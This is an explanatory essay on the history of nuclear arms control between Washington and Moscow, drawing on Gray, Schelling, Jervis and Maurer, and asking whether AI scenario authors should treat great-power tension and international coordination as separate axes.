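# Arms control between rival great powers, and whether rivalry and coordination should be separate axes in AI scenarios

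## Arms control, rivalry and scenario axes

Arms control is military cooperation between states that might one day fight each other. The best-known examples are the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), which began with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The last, the 2010 New START treaty, capped each side's long-range nuclear weapons and expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries signed some of these agreements when relations were bad and let others fail when relations were fairly good. Scholars disagree about how closely arms control follows the state of relations.

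The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue of treaties for members of the US Congress, describes Cold War arms control progress as often slow and subject to the "tenor" of overall US–Soviet relations. The political scientists Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that arms control does not require good relations, because states have signed agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad.

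Anyone who writes scenarios has to take a side in this disagreement, knowingly or not. A scenario describes one possible future. Authors usually build a set of them by choosing a few uncertain factors, called axes, and combining two or more values of each. Scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) might have one axis for relations between the great powers and another for international coordination on AI. If coordination simply follows relations, the second axis adds nothing and the author should merge the two. But if great powers can agree while hostile, or fail to agree while friendly, merging the axes leaves out those futures, which are half of the combinations when each axis has two values.

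Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, but the three leaders announced no arms control talks. It is hard to judge from the summit alone whether such a friendly meeting should raise an author's estimate of the chance of a binding AI agreement. The nuclear record since 1963 is the obvious place to look for evidence.

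### What counts as arms control

In 1961 the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the standard definition of arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it breaks out, and to cut the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, notes that they defined arms control by its goals and left its content open. The definition therefore covers limits on the number or type of weapons, on where troops may go and on how armies may use a weapon, as well as measures against accidental war. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states.

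The definition does not require anyone to give up weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, warns that by some measures the level of armament may not fall at all. For example, the US–Soviet agreement of 1972 on offensive missiles stopped both sides from starting to build new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, at a time when the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union 1,618. Arms control can also include a hotline between leaders, which limits no weapons. Disarmament, the complete elimination of some military capability, is a much narrower idea.

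### Rivalry, tension and coordination

Rivalry is a lasting contest between two states that each treat the other as a main adversary. Tension is how hostile their relations are at a given time, and it rises and falls while the rivalry lasts. The US–Soviet rivalry ran throughout the Cold War, but its tension varied. The two states came close to war in October 1962, when American aircraft found Soviet missile bases in Cuba. Tension eased around 1970 and rose again after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Détente means a period of reduced tension between rivals, especially between these two in the 1970s. Masters and Baumgartner's Council on Foreign Relations timeline, *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, dates the US–Soviet détente from 1969 to 1979.

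The distinction matters because constant rivalry cannot explain why agreements came in some years and not others. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a test ban in 1963, signed no new limit on nuclear weapons between 1980 and 1986, and agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in 1987. They were rivals throughout, but the tension between them changed, so tension might help explain the timing. Earlier attempts involving the same two main rivals also had different results. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, includes among its cases President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual overflights, which failed, and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which partly worked before it collapsed.

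Rivalry could still explain why two states want arms control at all, since friendly states have little reason to limit each other's weapons. Testing that claim requires comparing pairs of states rather than years within the Cold War.

After 1991 the rivalry becomes hard to date. The George W. Bush administration argued that the United States no longer needed many of the detailed rules in its 1991 treaty with Moscow because the two countries were no longer enemies. Masters and Baumgartner see a renewed era of rivalry from 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. So if a treaty failed around 2000, calm relations may not have been enough to produce agreement, or the two governments may have seen less need for one because they no longer thought of each other as enemies.

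Tension also needs to be measured independently of arms control. Masters and Baumgartner write that the hopeful mood of détente was most apparent in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT. That is reasonable as history, but if the signing of SALT is part of the evidence that relations were good, it is circular to conclude that SALT coincided with good relations. Wars, military crises, sanctions and threats are safer evidence, although they do not always indicate the same level of tension. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, American allies were worrying about how close Trump had grown to Xi and Putin, while Russia was still fighting in Ukraine and sanctions still barred most Russian businesses from trading with the West.

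Coordination is agreed restraint between states, which excludes what a state does alone. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a 1985 article on how rivals slow arms races, separates unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. The difference between them can be small. In November 2001 Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, and he planned to do so without a treaty. Putin wanted a legally binding document and got one in May 2002, with the same numbers in it. This turned unilateral restraint into coordination without changing American plans.

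That case is less unusual than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service notes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces significantly. A scenario in which the powers sign an agreement may therefore differ very little from one in which they do not.

### Grades and stages of coordination

A four-grade scale measures coordination better than a yes-or-no measure, which would count a hotline and a team of inspectors as the same. The grades are declaration, communication channel, unverified limit and verified limit.

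In a declaration, states endorse a principle without accepting any limits. In the Shenzhen text, for example, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated an older formula that no country can win a nuclear war and none should ever fight one. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours disarmament, finds the text weaker than a 2022 statement by the same three countries plus Britain and France, because the earlier statement also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

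A communication channel lets rivals warn and question each other. Examples include the 1963 hotline and a 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow tell each other about missile launches. Channels can remain in use after stronger measures end. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it ended inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

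The third grade is a limit without verification, meaning that the agreement gives the parties no way to check each other's compliance. The clearest case is Bush and Putin's 2002 treaty, which contained no monitoring rules and did not even define the "strategic nuclear warheads" it limited. A verified limit includes provisions for checking compliance. Under New START, for example, each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. States can also check some limits with their own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. Egel and Vaynman point out that satellites allowed the superpowers to do without inspections in some agreements from the 1970s onwards. Limits checked only this way also belong in the verified grade, at its weaker end.

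An agreement's grade is separate from how long it lasts. Governments sign an agreement, legislatures approve it, the parties comply or cheat, and the agreement lasts or collapses. New START went from signing to expiry in sixteen years. The US and Russian presidents signed it on 8 April 2010. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, they signed the ratification laws in January and February 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February. Both countries finished their reductions by the deadline in February 2018 and extended the treaty in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

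Relations were very different at those dates. Barack Obama had called for a "reset" with Moscow in 2009, but the two sides completed their cuts four years after Russia took Crimea. Whether New START counts as arms control under low or high tension therefore depends on whether one looks at its signing or at compliance.

A state can also observe a limit without ratifying the treaty that contains it. The US Senate voted down the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, but the United States kept up the moratorium on nuclear tests that it had begun in 1992. A treaty can also end without having failed, as the 2002 treaty did in 2011 when New START replaced it.

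### The main agreements and exits

The dates below are for agreements between Washington and Moscow and for wider agreements that both governments signed. They come mainly from the Congressional Research Service and from Masters and Baumgartner.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Washington and Moscow set up a hotline between their leaders |
| August 1963 | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty |
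| July 1968 | The same three countries sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| May 1972 | SALT I: an interim agreement on offensive missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty |
| June 1979 | SALT II signed |
| January 1980 | President Carter asks the Senate to stop considering SALT II |
| December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty signed |
| 1988 | Agreement on notice of ballistic missile launches |
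| November 1990 | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) signed |
| July 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) signed; in force from December 1994 |
| March 1992 | Open Skies Treaty signed; in force from January 2002 |
| January 1993 | START II signed; it never enters into force |
| September 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opens for signature |
| October 1999 | US Senate rejects the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
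| May 2002 | Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT, or Moscow Treaty) signed |
| June 2002 | The United States leaves the ABM Treaty; Russia abandons START II |
| December 2007 | Russia suspends its participation in the CFE Treaty |
| December 2009 | START I expires |
| April 2010 | New START signed; in force from February 2011 |
| August 2019 | The United States leaves the INF Treaty, which lapses |
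| November 2020 | The United States leaves the Open Skies Treaty |
| February 2021 | Washington and Moscow extend New START by five years |
| January 2022 | Five nuclear powers issue a declaration on preventing nuclear war |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends its participation in New START |
| November 2023 | Russia leaves the CFE Treaty and revokes its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty |
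| February 2026 | New START expires without a successor |
| November 2026 | The United States, China and Russia issue the Shenzhen declaration |

Five major treaties (INF, CFE, START I, Open Skies and START II) were signed within little more than five years around the end of the Cold War. They support the idea that agreements follow good relations, but because all five came from a single thaw, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

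### Two axes, four worlds

Two axes with two values each make four possible worlds. If one axis is tension and the other is coordination, the four worlds are as follows, each with a possible historical example.

| | Coordination succeeds | Coordination fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Low tension** | Calm relations and working limits (SALT I, 1972) | Calm relations and no working limits (the Senate's vote on the test ban, 1999) |
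| **High tension** | Hostile relations and working limits (the INF Treaty, 1987) | Hostile relations and no working limits (SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan) |

Before filling in the cells, an author has to define success. A workable threshold is a limit on weapons, verified or not, that enters into force. Failure then means that no such limit takes effect or that a party abandons one. Hotlines and declarations may be welcome, but they don't meet this threshold.

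If arms control closely follows relations between rivals, nearly every case will be either a success under low tension or a failure under high tension. The argument for separate axes depends on the off-diagonal cases, which are success under high tension and failure under low tension. Suppose an author gives even odds to high and low tension, and even odds to success and failure. If the two factors are independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25 per cent. If they are perfectly correlated, success under low tension and failure under high tension have a probability of 50 per cent each, and the off-diagonal cases have none. Keeping two axes would then devote half of the scenarios to futures that will not happen, whereas merging the axes when the factors are independent would leave out futures with a combined probability of one half. The real relationship presumably lies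 somewhere in between, and the only way to find out where is to count cases.

The cases are hard to place in the table. Egel and Vaynman offer the INF Treaty as their main example of an agreement from a tense period, but the negotiations began in 1980, broke off in 1983, resumed in 1985 and ended under a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Whether the treaty belongs in the "high tension" row depends a good deal on which of those years the author looks at.

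Even if arms control agreements always coincided with calm relations, that would not show which caused the other. The Congressional Research Service notes that formal arms talks were often one of the few channels of communication between Washington and Moscow, and that inspections and openness can build confidence between wary adversaries. Some of the calm around a treaty may therefore result from the negotiations themselves.

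## The view that arms control follows the state of relations

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised US officials on nuclear policy, made the sharpest case for a single axis. In *House of Cards* (1992), he concluded that arms control has never worked because it never can. He argued that the more two states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in seriously limiting their weapons. Borrowing a phrase from the columnist George Will, Gray wrote that arms control must therefore be either impossible or unimportant. Bauer describes a similar paradox in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, where arms control is impossible when states need it and unnecessary when they can have it.

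### Gray's paradox

The argument has four premises.

1. States arm because of their political aims, so states with opposed aims arm against each other.
2. A hostile state will refuse any limit that would stop it from pursuing its aims.
3. Friendly states do not threaten each other, so they have no need of limits.
4. Negotiating and signing treaties does not make hostile states less hostile.

If all four are true, a treaty reflects the state of relations between two countries but does not affect it.

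Gray had been arguing for years that politics drives armament. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in his *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he traced the US–Soviet military rivalry to a partly geopolitical, partly ideological antagonism. He was criticizing an American theory of arms control which held that weapons add dangers of their own to a political conflict, and that negotiators can reduce those dangers as a technical matter without settling the conflict. That theory amounts to a case for treating rivalry and coordination as separate axes. Gray thought the phrase "arms race" had misled people into imagining a system that ran by itself. He replied that the Soviet defence establishment followed its five-year plans and paid more attention to the overall American defence effort than to any particular American weapon.

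Gray's own account, however, makes armament less political than the paradox requires. He attributed individual Soviet programmes largely to inertia and bureaucratic politics, and he expected big shifts in American defence spending to eventually affect Soviet spending. If a state builds some of its weapons out of habit, or because its rival is building, it could give those up without giving up any political aim. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) goes further than Gray and argues that America's adversaries arm with minimal regard for what the United States does. She quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

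The argument today centres on the claim that hostile states refuse real limits. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, reasons from the aims of the three largest nuclear powers. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their militaries to do so. They therefore have no reason to trade those build-ups for a "stability" that favours Washington. He supports talking to both governments but warns against turning the talks into negotiations. He wrote this in June 2025, and New START expired eight months later without a successor, as one would expect from his argument.

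Trachtenberg points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control with Britain or France. That is true of close allies, but many pairs of states are neither allies nor enemies. The United States and Russia were on good terms in 1992 but still had thousands of nuclear warheads between them, which would matter again if relations soured. A government that expects relations to sour has a reason to agree on limits while it can. Gray himself predicted in 1999 that Russia would return as a military challenge and would immediately threaten Ukraine and the Baltic states.

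The remaining premise is that an end to political hostility can lead to arms control, but arms control cannot end the hostility. Payne (2020) summarises it this way in a tribute to Gray also called *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. Dodge cites the American diplomat George Kennan, who wrote of the failed disarmament talks of 1925 to 1935 that armaments were a symptom of bad international relations rather than their cause. She adds that New START did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2014, three years after the treaty took effect. This shows that a treaty can fail to keep relations from worsening, but not that treaties never improve them.

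Payne, Trachtenberg and Dodge all published these works with the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that Gray co-founded, so their agreement with him is not independent support. Brown's agreement is stronger evidence because he served in the administration that signed SALT II. According to Payne, Brown said at a 1994 conference that the US–Soviet political relationship had decided the fate of arms control "much more than the other way around", which leaves room for some influence in the other direction.

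### Opposed aims or bad relations?

People who hold this view tend to conflate rivalry and tension, which are different obstacles to arms control. Trachtenberg describes opposed aims, which are part of rivalry. Payne is referring to tension when he writes that arms control went better once relations improved and worse once they became hostile again.

If opposed aims are enough to prevent meaningful arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union should have achieved none from the 1940s until at least the late 1980s, even during détente, and a friendly summit between rivals should not raise estimates of the chance of a treaty. If tension is the obstacle, agreements should form when tension eases and break down when it rises, and a friendly summit might raise those estimates. Only the claim about tension supports merging an axis for the state of relations with an axis for coordination.

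### The evidence for the view

Three periods fit the claim about tension well. Washington and Moscow signed no treaty restricting their nuclear programmes in the first years of the Cold War, and the first such treaty was the Partial Test Ban of 1963. Between 1987 and 1993, as the Cold War ended, they signed the most far-reaching agreements on record. After that, relations with Russia worsened and most of the agreements ended.

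The middle period is the most impressive because both the number of agreements and their depth increased, though all of them came from a single thaw in relations. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, and in START the two sides agreed to "slash" their long-range arsenals, in the words of *The Future of Arms Control*. Dodge credits the INF Treaty to the change in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev. She also notes that the United States has unilaterally cut its short-range nuclear weapons by more than 90 per cent from their Cold War peak. We would expect this from Gray's paradox, since a state that no longer feels threatened can cut its weapons without a treaty.

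Two treaties from that thaw show the whole cycle. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set quotas for tanks, artillery, helicopters and aircraft. Sixteen NATO states and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO countries suspend participation in Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023). It was meant to stop the two blocs from massing forces near their shared borders, but the Soviet bloc was already crumbling, according to PBS's *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws* (2023). The treaty became possible just as the need for it passed, and by the time it entered into force in November 1992, neither the Warsaw Pact nor the Soviet Union existed.

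Russia then withdrew from the treaty in stages. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation by decree in July 2007. In 2015, the year after Russia took Crimea, Moscow announced it would stop attending the treaty's consultative group, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). Russia completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine, and NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty. The American government gave both the withdrawal and the war as reasons for the suspension in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023).

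The start of this decline is harder to reconcile with the view. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty a year before Russia invaded Georgia. Dodge dates Russia's open hostility to 2007, citing Putin's speech in Munich that February. The suspension fits the view if a hostile speech counts as high tension, but if high tension requires a war or a military crisis, the treaty began to fail first. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the Russian Federation's Decision to Withdraw from the CFE* (2023) also dates the erosion of European security arrangements mainly from 2007. But Russia's suspension of the treaty that year was part of that erosion, so using the date to measure tension would be circular.

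Under the Open Skies Treaty, each member may fly unarmed observation aircraft over the entire territory of any other at 72 hours' notice. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, when relations were hostile, and Moscow rejected it as spying. George H. W. Bush revived it in May 1989, when relations were friendlier, and the United States, Russia and most of Europe had a treaty by March 1992. This is about as close as the history of arms control comes to an experiment on whether better relations make agreement possible.

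Other things besides relations changed between those dates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) explains that the Soviet Union had turned Eisenhower down partly because it thought the United States had more to gain from the flights. By 1989 both countries had satellites, so the flights could show either of them little that was new. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, links Moscow's change of mind to glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness at home. Because better relations, better satellites and a different kind of Soviet government all arrived together, this case alone cannot show how much each contributed.

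The end of Open Skies also fits the view only loosely. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Moscow and the Baltic exclave of Kaliningrad and along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Trachtenberg blames the Russian violations for the exit. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia then demanded that the remaining members not share their flight data with the United States. When they refused, Russia announced that it would leave too. It had left by December 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021).

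Yet Russia had taken Crimea in 2014, more than six years before the American exit. The flights mostly continued after that, and the members had flown about 1,500 by October 2019. Bad relations made the treaty useful to Ukraine, which in 2014 invited special flights to help monitor activity along its border with Russia. A defender of the view can reasonably answer that treaties respond to relations with a delay, but then has to say how long the delay is. Relations between great powers worsen so often that, without a fixed limit, a defender could attribute almost any treaty's failure to some earlier quarrel.

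### What the view predicts

Applied to the table of four worlds, the paradox gives the following predictions.

| | Coordination succeeds | Coordination fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Low tension** | Possible, but neither side needs the limits | Possible, and does little harm |
| **High tension** | Should not happen, unless the agreement limits little | The normal result |

Under the paradox, only one of the two off-diagonal cells should be empty, the one where rivals agree to arms control. Friendly states won't necessarily sign treaties, and may well not bother if they don't need limits. There is some evidence that they don't. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former champions of binding treaties decided in the 1990s that voluntary transparency and joint projects would reduce nuclear dangers faster than long negotiations and ratification battles.

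This weakens the case for merging the axes. Suppose high and low tension are equally likely and that agreement never happens under high tension. If low tension always brings agreement, there are only two possible worlds, each with a probability of 50 per cent, and a single axis loses nothing. But if low tension brings agreement only half the time, low tension without agreement has a probability of 25 per cent, and a merged axis leaves it out. Merging the axes is therefore justified only if good relations reliably produce agreements, and the main evidence for that is a single case, the thaw of 1987 to 1993.

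### When does an agreement "limit little"?

The view is most vulnerable to cases in which arms control succeeded under high tension. Its defenders reply that any agreement hostile states sign will not restrain weapons that either side cares about. Dodge makes this argument about SALT. She writes that it achieved none of the limitation Americans had expected, and that Moscow's strategic nuclear weapons increased about four-fold between 1972 and 1985.

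The fallback may be correct. The Congressional Research Service, which has no stake in Gray's argument, also found that Cold War agreements rarely changed planned forces much. But together with the rest of the paradox, the fallback fits any outcome, so the theory does not help predict treaties. If hostile states fail to agree, arms control was impossible, and if they do agree, the agreement limited little. If friendly states agree, they did not need to, and if they fail to agree, it did not matter. Payne reports that Gray found the paradox in nearly all of the twentieth century's experience "with arms control or its absence".

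The view is testable only if its defenders define "limits little" before they look at how an agreement turned out. The 1972 SALT agreement on offensive missiles, for example, froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so it was a real limit on launchers and almost none on warheads. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the warhead numbers could pick warheads and conclude that the agreement limited little.

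The definition also has to cover limits on either side. Gray argued that the Soviet Union used the ABM Treaty to shut down a competition in missile defence technology, and Trachtenberg cites the treaty as the prime example of Moscow using arms control to hold back American technology. The treaty may have been a bad bargain for the United States, but it was a substantial limit because it stopped the country from building defences it could have built. CFE also restricted one side after the other had stopped participating. In 2023, sixteen years after Russia suspended its participation, Sullivan said that suspending the treaty would lift restrictions on NATO's planning, deployments and exercises.

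One workable definition compares a treaty with the forces each government planned before signing it. The treaty counts as a constraint if it makes at least one side scrap weapons it meant to keep, cancel a programme or stay below a level it meant to reach. Plans are imperfect evidence, because governments sometimes announce weapons to bargain them away, but they at least predate the outcome.

The same test applies to treaties from calm years, and some will fail it. Bush and Putin's 2002 treaty would fail on the American side because it recorded cuts that Bush had already decided to make. If agreements from tense years fail much more often, the depth of arms control follows relations even when the signing of agreements does not, and a scenario author who cares about real limits can use one axis. If the two groups fail about equally often, tension does not explain why some agreements are empty,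 and the fallback does not defend the view.

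## The view that rivals reach agreements because they are rivals

Gray held that the states with the most reason to fear each other are the least able to limit their weapons. The opposite view is that their fear gives them a reason to limit them. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that a gain for the Russians was not necessarily a loss for the United States, because both could lose a nuclear war.

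### What enemies have in common

Schelling thought that the two sides shared an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, avoiding false alarms and loss of control, and keeping third parties from dragging them into a war. Both might also save money by giving up forces that cancelled each other out. He made an exception only for a Soviet Union that had already decided to attack.

The political scientist Robert Jervis called this idea the "fundamental postulate" of arms control. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), he explains that it means not only that enemies can find something to cooperate on, but that they have strong reasons to cooperate on the weapons they point at each other.

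The main example is the fear of surprise attack. Suppose each side's missiles could destroy most of the other's on the ground. In a crisis, a government that wants peace might still attack if it thinks the other side is about to. The other government can work this out, which gives it a reason to attack even sooner.

A simple calculation shows how limits could discourage a first strike. Let P be the value a state puts on continued peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which it strikes second. If the state waits, and believes its rival will attack with probability q, it can expect (1 − q)P + qS. It does better by attacking if q is greater than (P − F)/(P − S). If peace is worth 0, striking first −80 and striking second −100, the state attacks only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to attack. If an agreement makes missiles harder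 to destroy, so that striking first is worth −95, the threshold rises to 95 per cent.

Between friends, q is close to zero and none of this matters. In a severe crisis, q might be high enough for the difference between 80 and 95 per cent to determine whether there is a war. Danger should therefore make rivals more interested in limits.

Jervis accepts the postulate but thinks arms controllers gave it too much weight. They compared striking first with striking second and neglected the value of peace. If a state expects to decline, so that peace is worth −40 to it, the threshold for striking first falls from the original 80 per cent to 67 per cent. A treaty on missiles does nothing about the decline. He also finds it hard to name a single war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it started. Most wars come from political conflicts that arms control cannot resolve. If leaders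 believe that only superior forces deter an enemy, just one side can feel secure and there is little to agree on.

### Trust and past cheating

Schelling thought that rivals could agree on arms control without trusting each other, though people often say that trust is necessary. He thought that pretending to trust each other could get in the way, because it made their common interest harder to see. He pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Egel and Vaynman similarly argue that a government signing a modern treaty doesn't need to believe that its rival is honest, only that the rival sees some benefit in the deal.

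They also deny that a state must have kept its old agreements before others will sign a new one with it. The Soviet Union broke the terms of SALT II by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and by encrypting test data. It broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The two sides still concluded the INF Treaty, and did not deal with the Soviet violations until 1989. This is good evidence that cheating does not rule out a new treaty, though a government that has caught its rival cheating may insist on much tougher inspections the next time.

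The evidence that states sign agreements in bad times as well as good is weaker. Egel and Vaynman offer illustrations rather than a count of agreements, but apart from the INF Treaty, their examples all come from calm periods: SALT I, the 2002 Moscow Treaty and some agreements between India and Pakistan. Their advice to negotiate in calm periods is easier to support. The Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures from the end of the Cold War, continued to reduce military risks after relations with Russia worsened.

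### Limits as a way of competing

In Schelling's account, rivals cooperate because they both fear war. The historian John Maurer, in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018), describes rivals who negotiate to gain an advantage. He argues that American leaders raced the Soviet Union in technologies where the United States was strong and used treaties to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong.

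START I is a clear example. The 1991 treaty required the Soviet Union to scrap half of its heavy land-based missiles and cut by nearly half the total weight its missiles could carry. The United States had no heavy missiles and was already below the weight limit, so it made no similar cuts. It could still make its smaller missiles more accurate.

Maurer (2021), in *Arms Control Among Rivals*, uses this history to advise Washington. The United States should refuse limits on weapons in which it has a decisive lead, such as missile defences. It should seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate, as with long-range nuclear forces. Where it does not want to compete, as with shorter-range nuclear weapons, it should let its rivals stay ahead, preferably in return for concessions elsewhere. Without this last part, a rival would have little reason to sign.

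Some of the evidence for American motives is weak. When Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, told the Senate in June 1972 that the United States would "vigorously pursue" missile defence technology under the ABM Treaty, he was trying to win over senators. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, complains that administrations often presented agreements to the Senate as a reason to fund new nuclear weapons. Officials' private requests are more convincing. In 1971 the Pentagon wanted a treaty that gave the United States four missile defence bases for every Soviet one, though the final treaty allowed each side two.

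The theory is also hard to refute. Nearly every treaty leaves some weapons unrestricted, and the United States led in many technologies, so a historian can usually find an American advantage afterwards. Private papers written before the signing are a better test, but Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), admits that evidence on Soviet motives is limited and mixed.

### Three purposes in one treaty

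Governments are rarely united about what a treaty is for. Maurer distinguishes three purposes and traces each to a different belief about what causes war.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What supporters want from a treaty | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Groups that promote war, such as the arms industry | Fewer weapons and weaker military lobbies | Until a more ambitious treaty replaces it |
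| Stability | Weapons that reward striking first | Limits on those weapons but not on safer ones | Permanently |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | A military balance that favours peaceful states | As long as it is useful |

People with different purposes can support the same treaty if they expect its benefits at different times. In the Nixon administration, officials at the State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban missile defences permanently because they thought them destabilizing. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States would eventually build the best defences in the world. Congress would not pay for many of them yet, so the two men wanted to hold the Soviet Union back in the meantime. The ABM Treaty immediately set strict limits, which satisfied the officials who wanted a ban, but it also let the Pentagon continue research and some testing, and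 let either side withdraw.

In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also took up the treaty, because they thought large cuts in missiles would be possible only if neither side had defences. By the late 1990s many of those who had wanted an advantage thought the technology was ready. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001. In this account, both the signing and the exit have more to do with American technology and politics than with relations between Washington and Moscow.

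A treaty is therefore poor evidence of friendship. Maurer warns political scientists against treating arms talks as proof that two states have become more cooperative.

### Why would both sides sign?

If both sides agree on the value of every weapon and care only about who is ahead, no treaty is possible, because whatever one side gains the other loses. A treaty therefore requires that they value some weapons differently or care about something besides who is ahead.

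The two sides may value the same limits differently. Suppose each has a weapon that it values at 2 but that the other would give up 5 to be rid of. If both scrap these weapons, each gains 3. Something like this happened in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States got a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage. In return it agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a large advantage close to home.

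Rivals may also reach an agreement because their forecasts differ. Laird could accept the ABM Treaty because he expected American technology to pull ahead while it was in force. Gray and Trachtenberg think the Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to hold American technology back. Each government could expect to benefit, but they could not both be right about who would gain more. A treaty that rests on different forecasts is therefore likely to come under strain once one side learns that its forecast was wrong. A treaty that rests on different valuations should last longer, since neither side has to be mistaken.

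The simplest reason for rivals to reach agreements is that arming costs them both money. If two states each spend a billion dollars on forces that cancel out, both can save the money without changing the balance between them. This works even for governments that care a great deal about their relative position. Schelling added that a large package of measures is easier to accept than a small one, because measures biased towards one side can offset measures biased towards the other.

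Maurer also allows that an agreement may come about because one side tricked the other, or because a leader in political trouble accepted a bad deal to win applause at home, as some observers believe Gorbachev did. These possibilities make the theory even harder to test.

A more useful prediction is that rivals reach agreements more easily when their forces are close to equal. The first American proposals would have frozen the arms race while the United States was ahead. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, the United States would have kept its atomic bombs for the time being while every other country gave up the right to build any. The Soviet Union refused. Maurer argues that agreement became easier around 1970, when the Soviet Union was approaching equality in numbers and American leaders could present equal limits as fair. If he is right, a scenario author should consider how evenly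 matched the rivals are, which can change even if tension stays the same.

### Why danger so often produces nothing

Most dangerous periods have not produced treaties. Relations between Washington and Moscow were terrible in the mid-1980s, and many experts thought arms control was dying. Schelling was one of the pessimists, as Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Schelling complained mainly that negotiators had become obsessed with numbers and had no theory of what they were trying to achieve. Although he had done the most to explain why enemies should cooperate, he did not foresee the INF Treaty, which was less than two years away.

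*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) helps to explain why danger has such mixed effects. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Cooperation is more likely when mutual cheating would do great harm, when a player loses little by being cheated, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Rising tension makes an unlimited arms race look more dangerous, which favours a deal. But it also makes being cheated look more dangerous and gives each side less reason to expect cooperation. Which effect is stronger will vary from case to case.

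Bargaining also makes agreement harder. According to political scientist Alex Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024), rivals want to avoid disaster but also want the best possible terms, and whichever side seems eager to negotiate encourages the other to demand more. A Russian official who wants to revive arms control has to persuade colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip for talks on Ukraine. The more the United States cares about a hotline with China, the more resolve China can show by not answering.

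Leaders also have to feel the danger. Weisiger thinks it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the threat of nuclear war real to them, and that each year without nuclear use makes that fear harder to create. NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise may have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack, but it is unclear whether this made either government more willing to negotiate.

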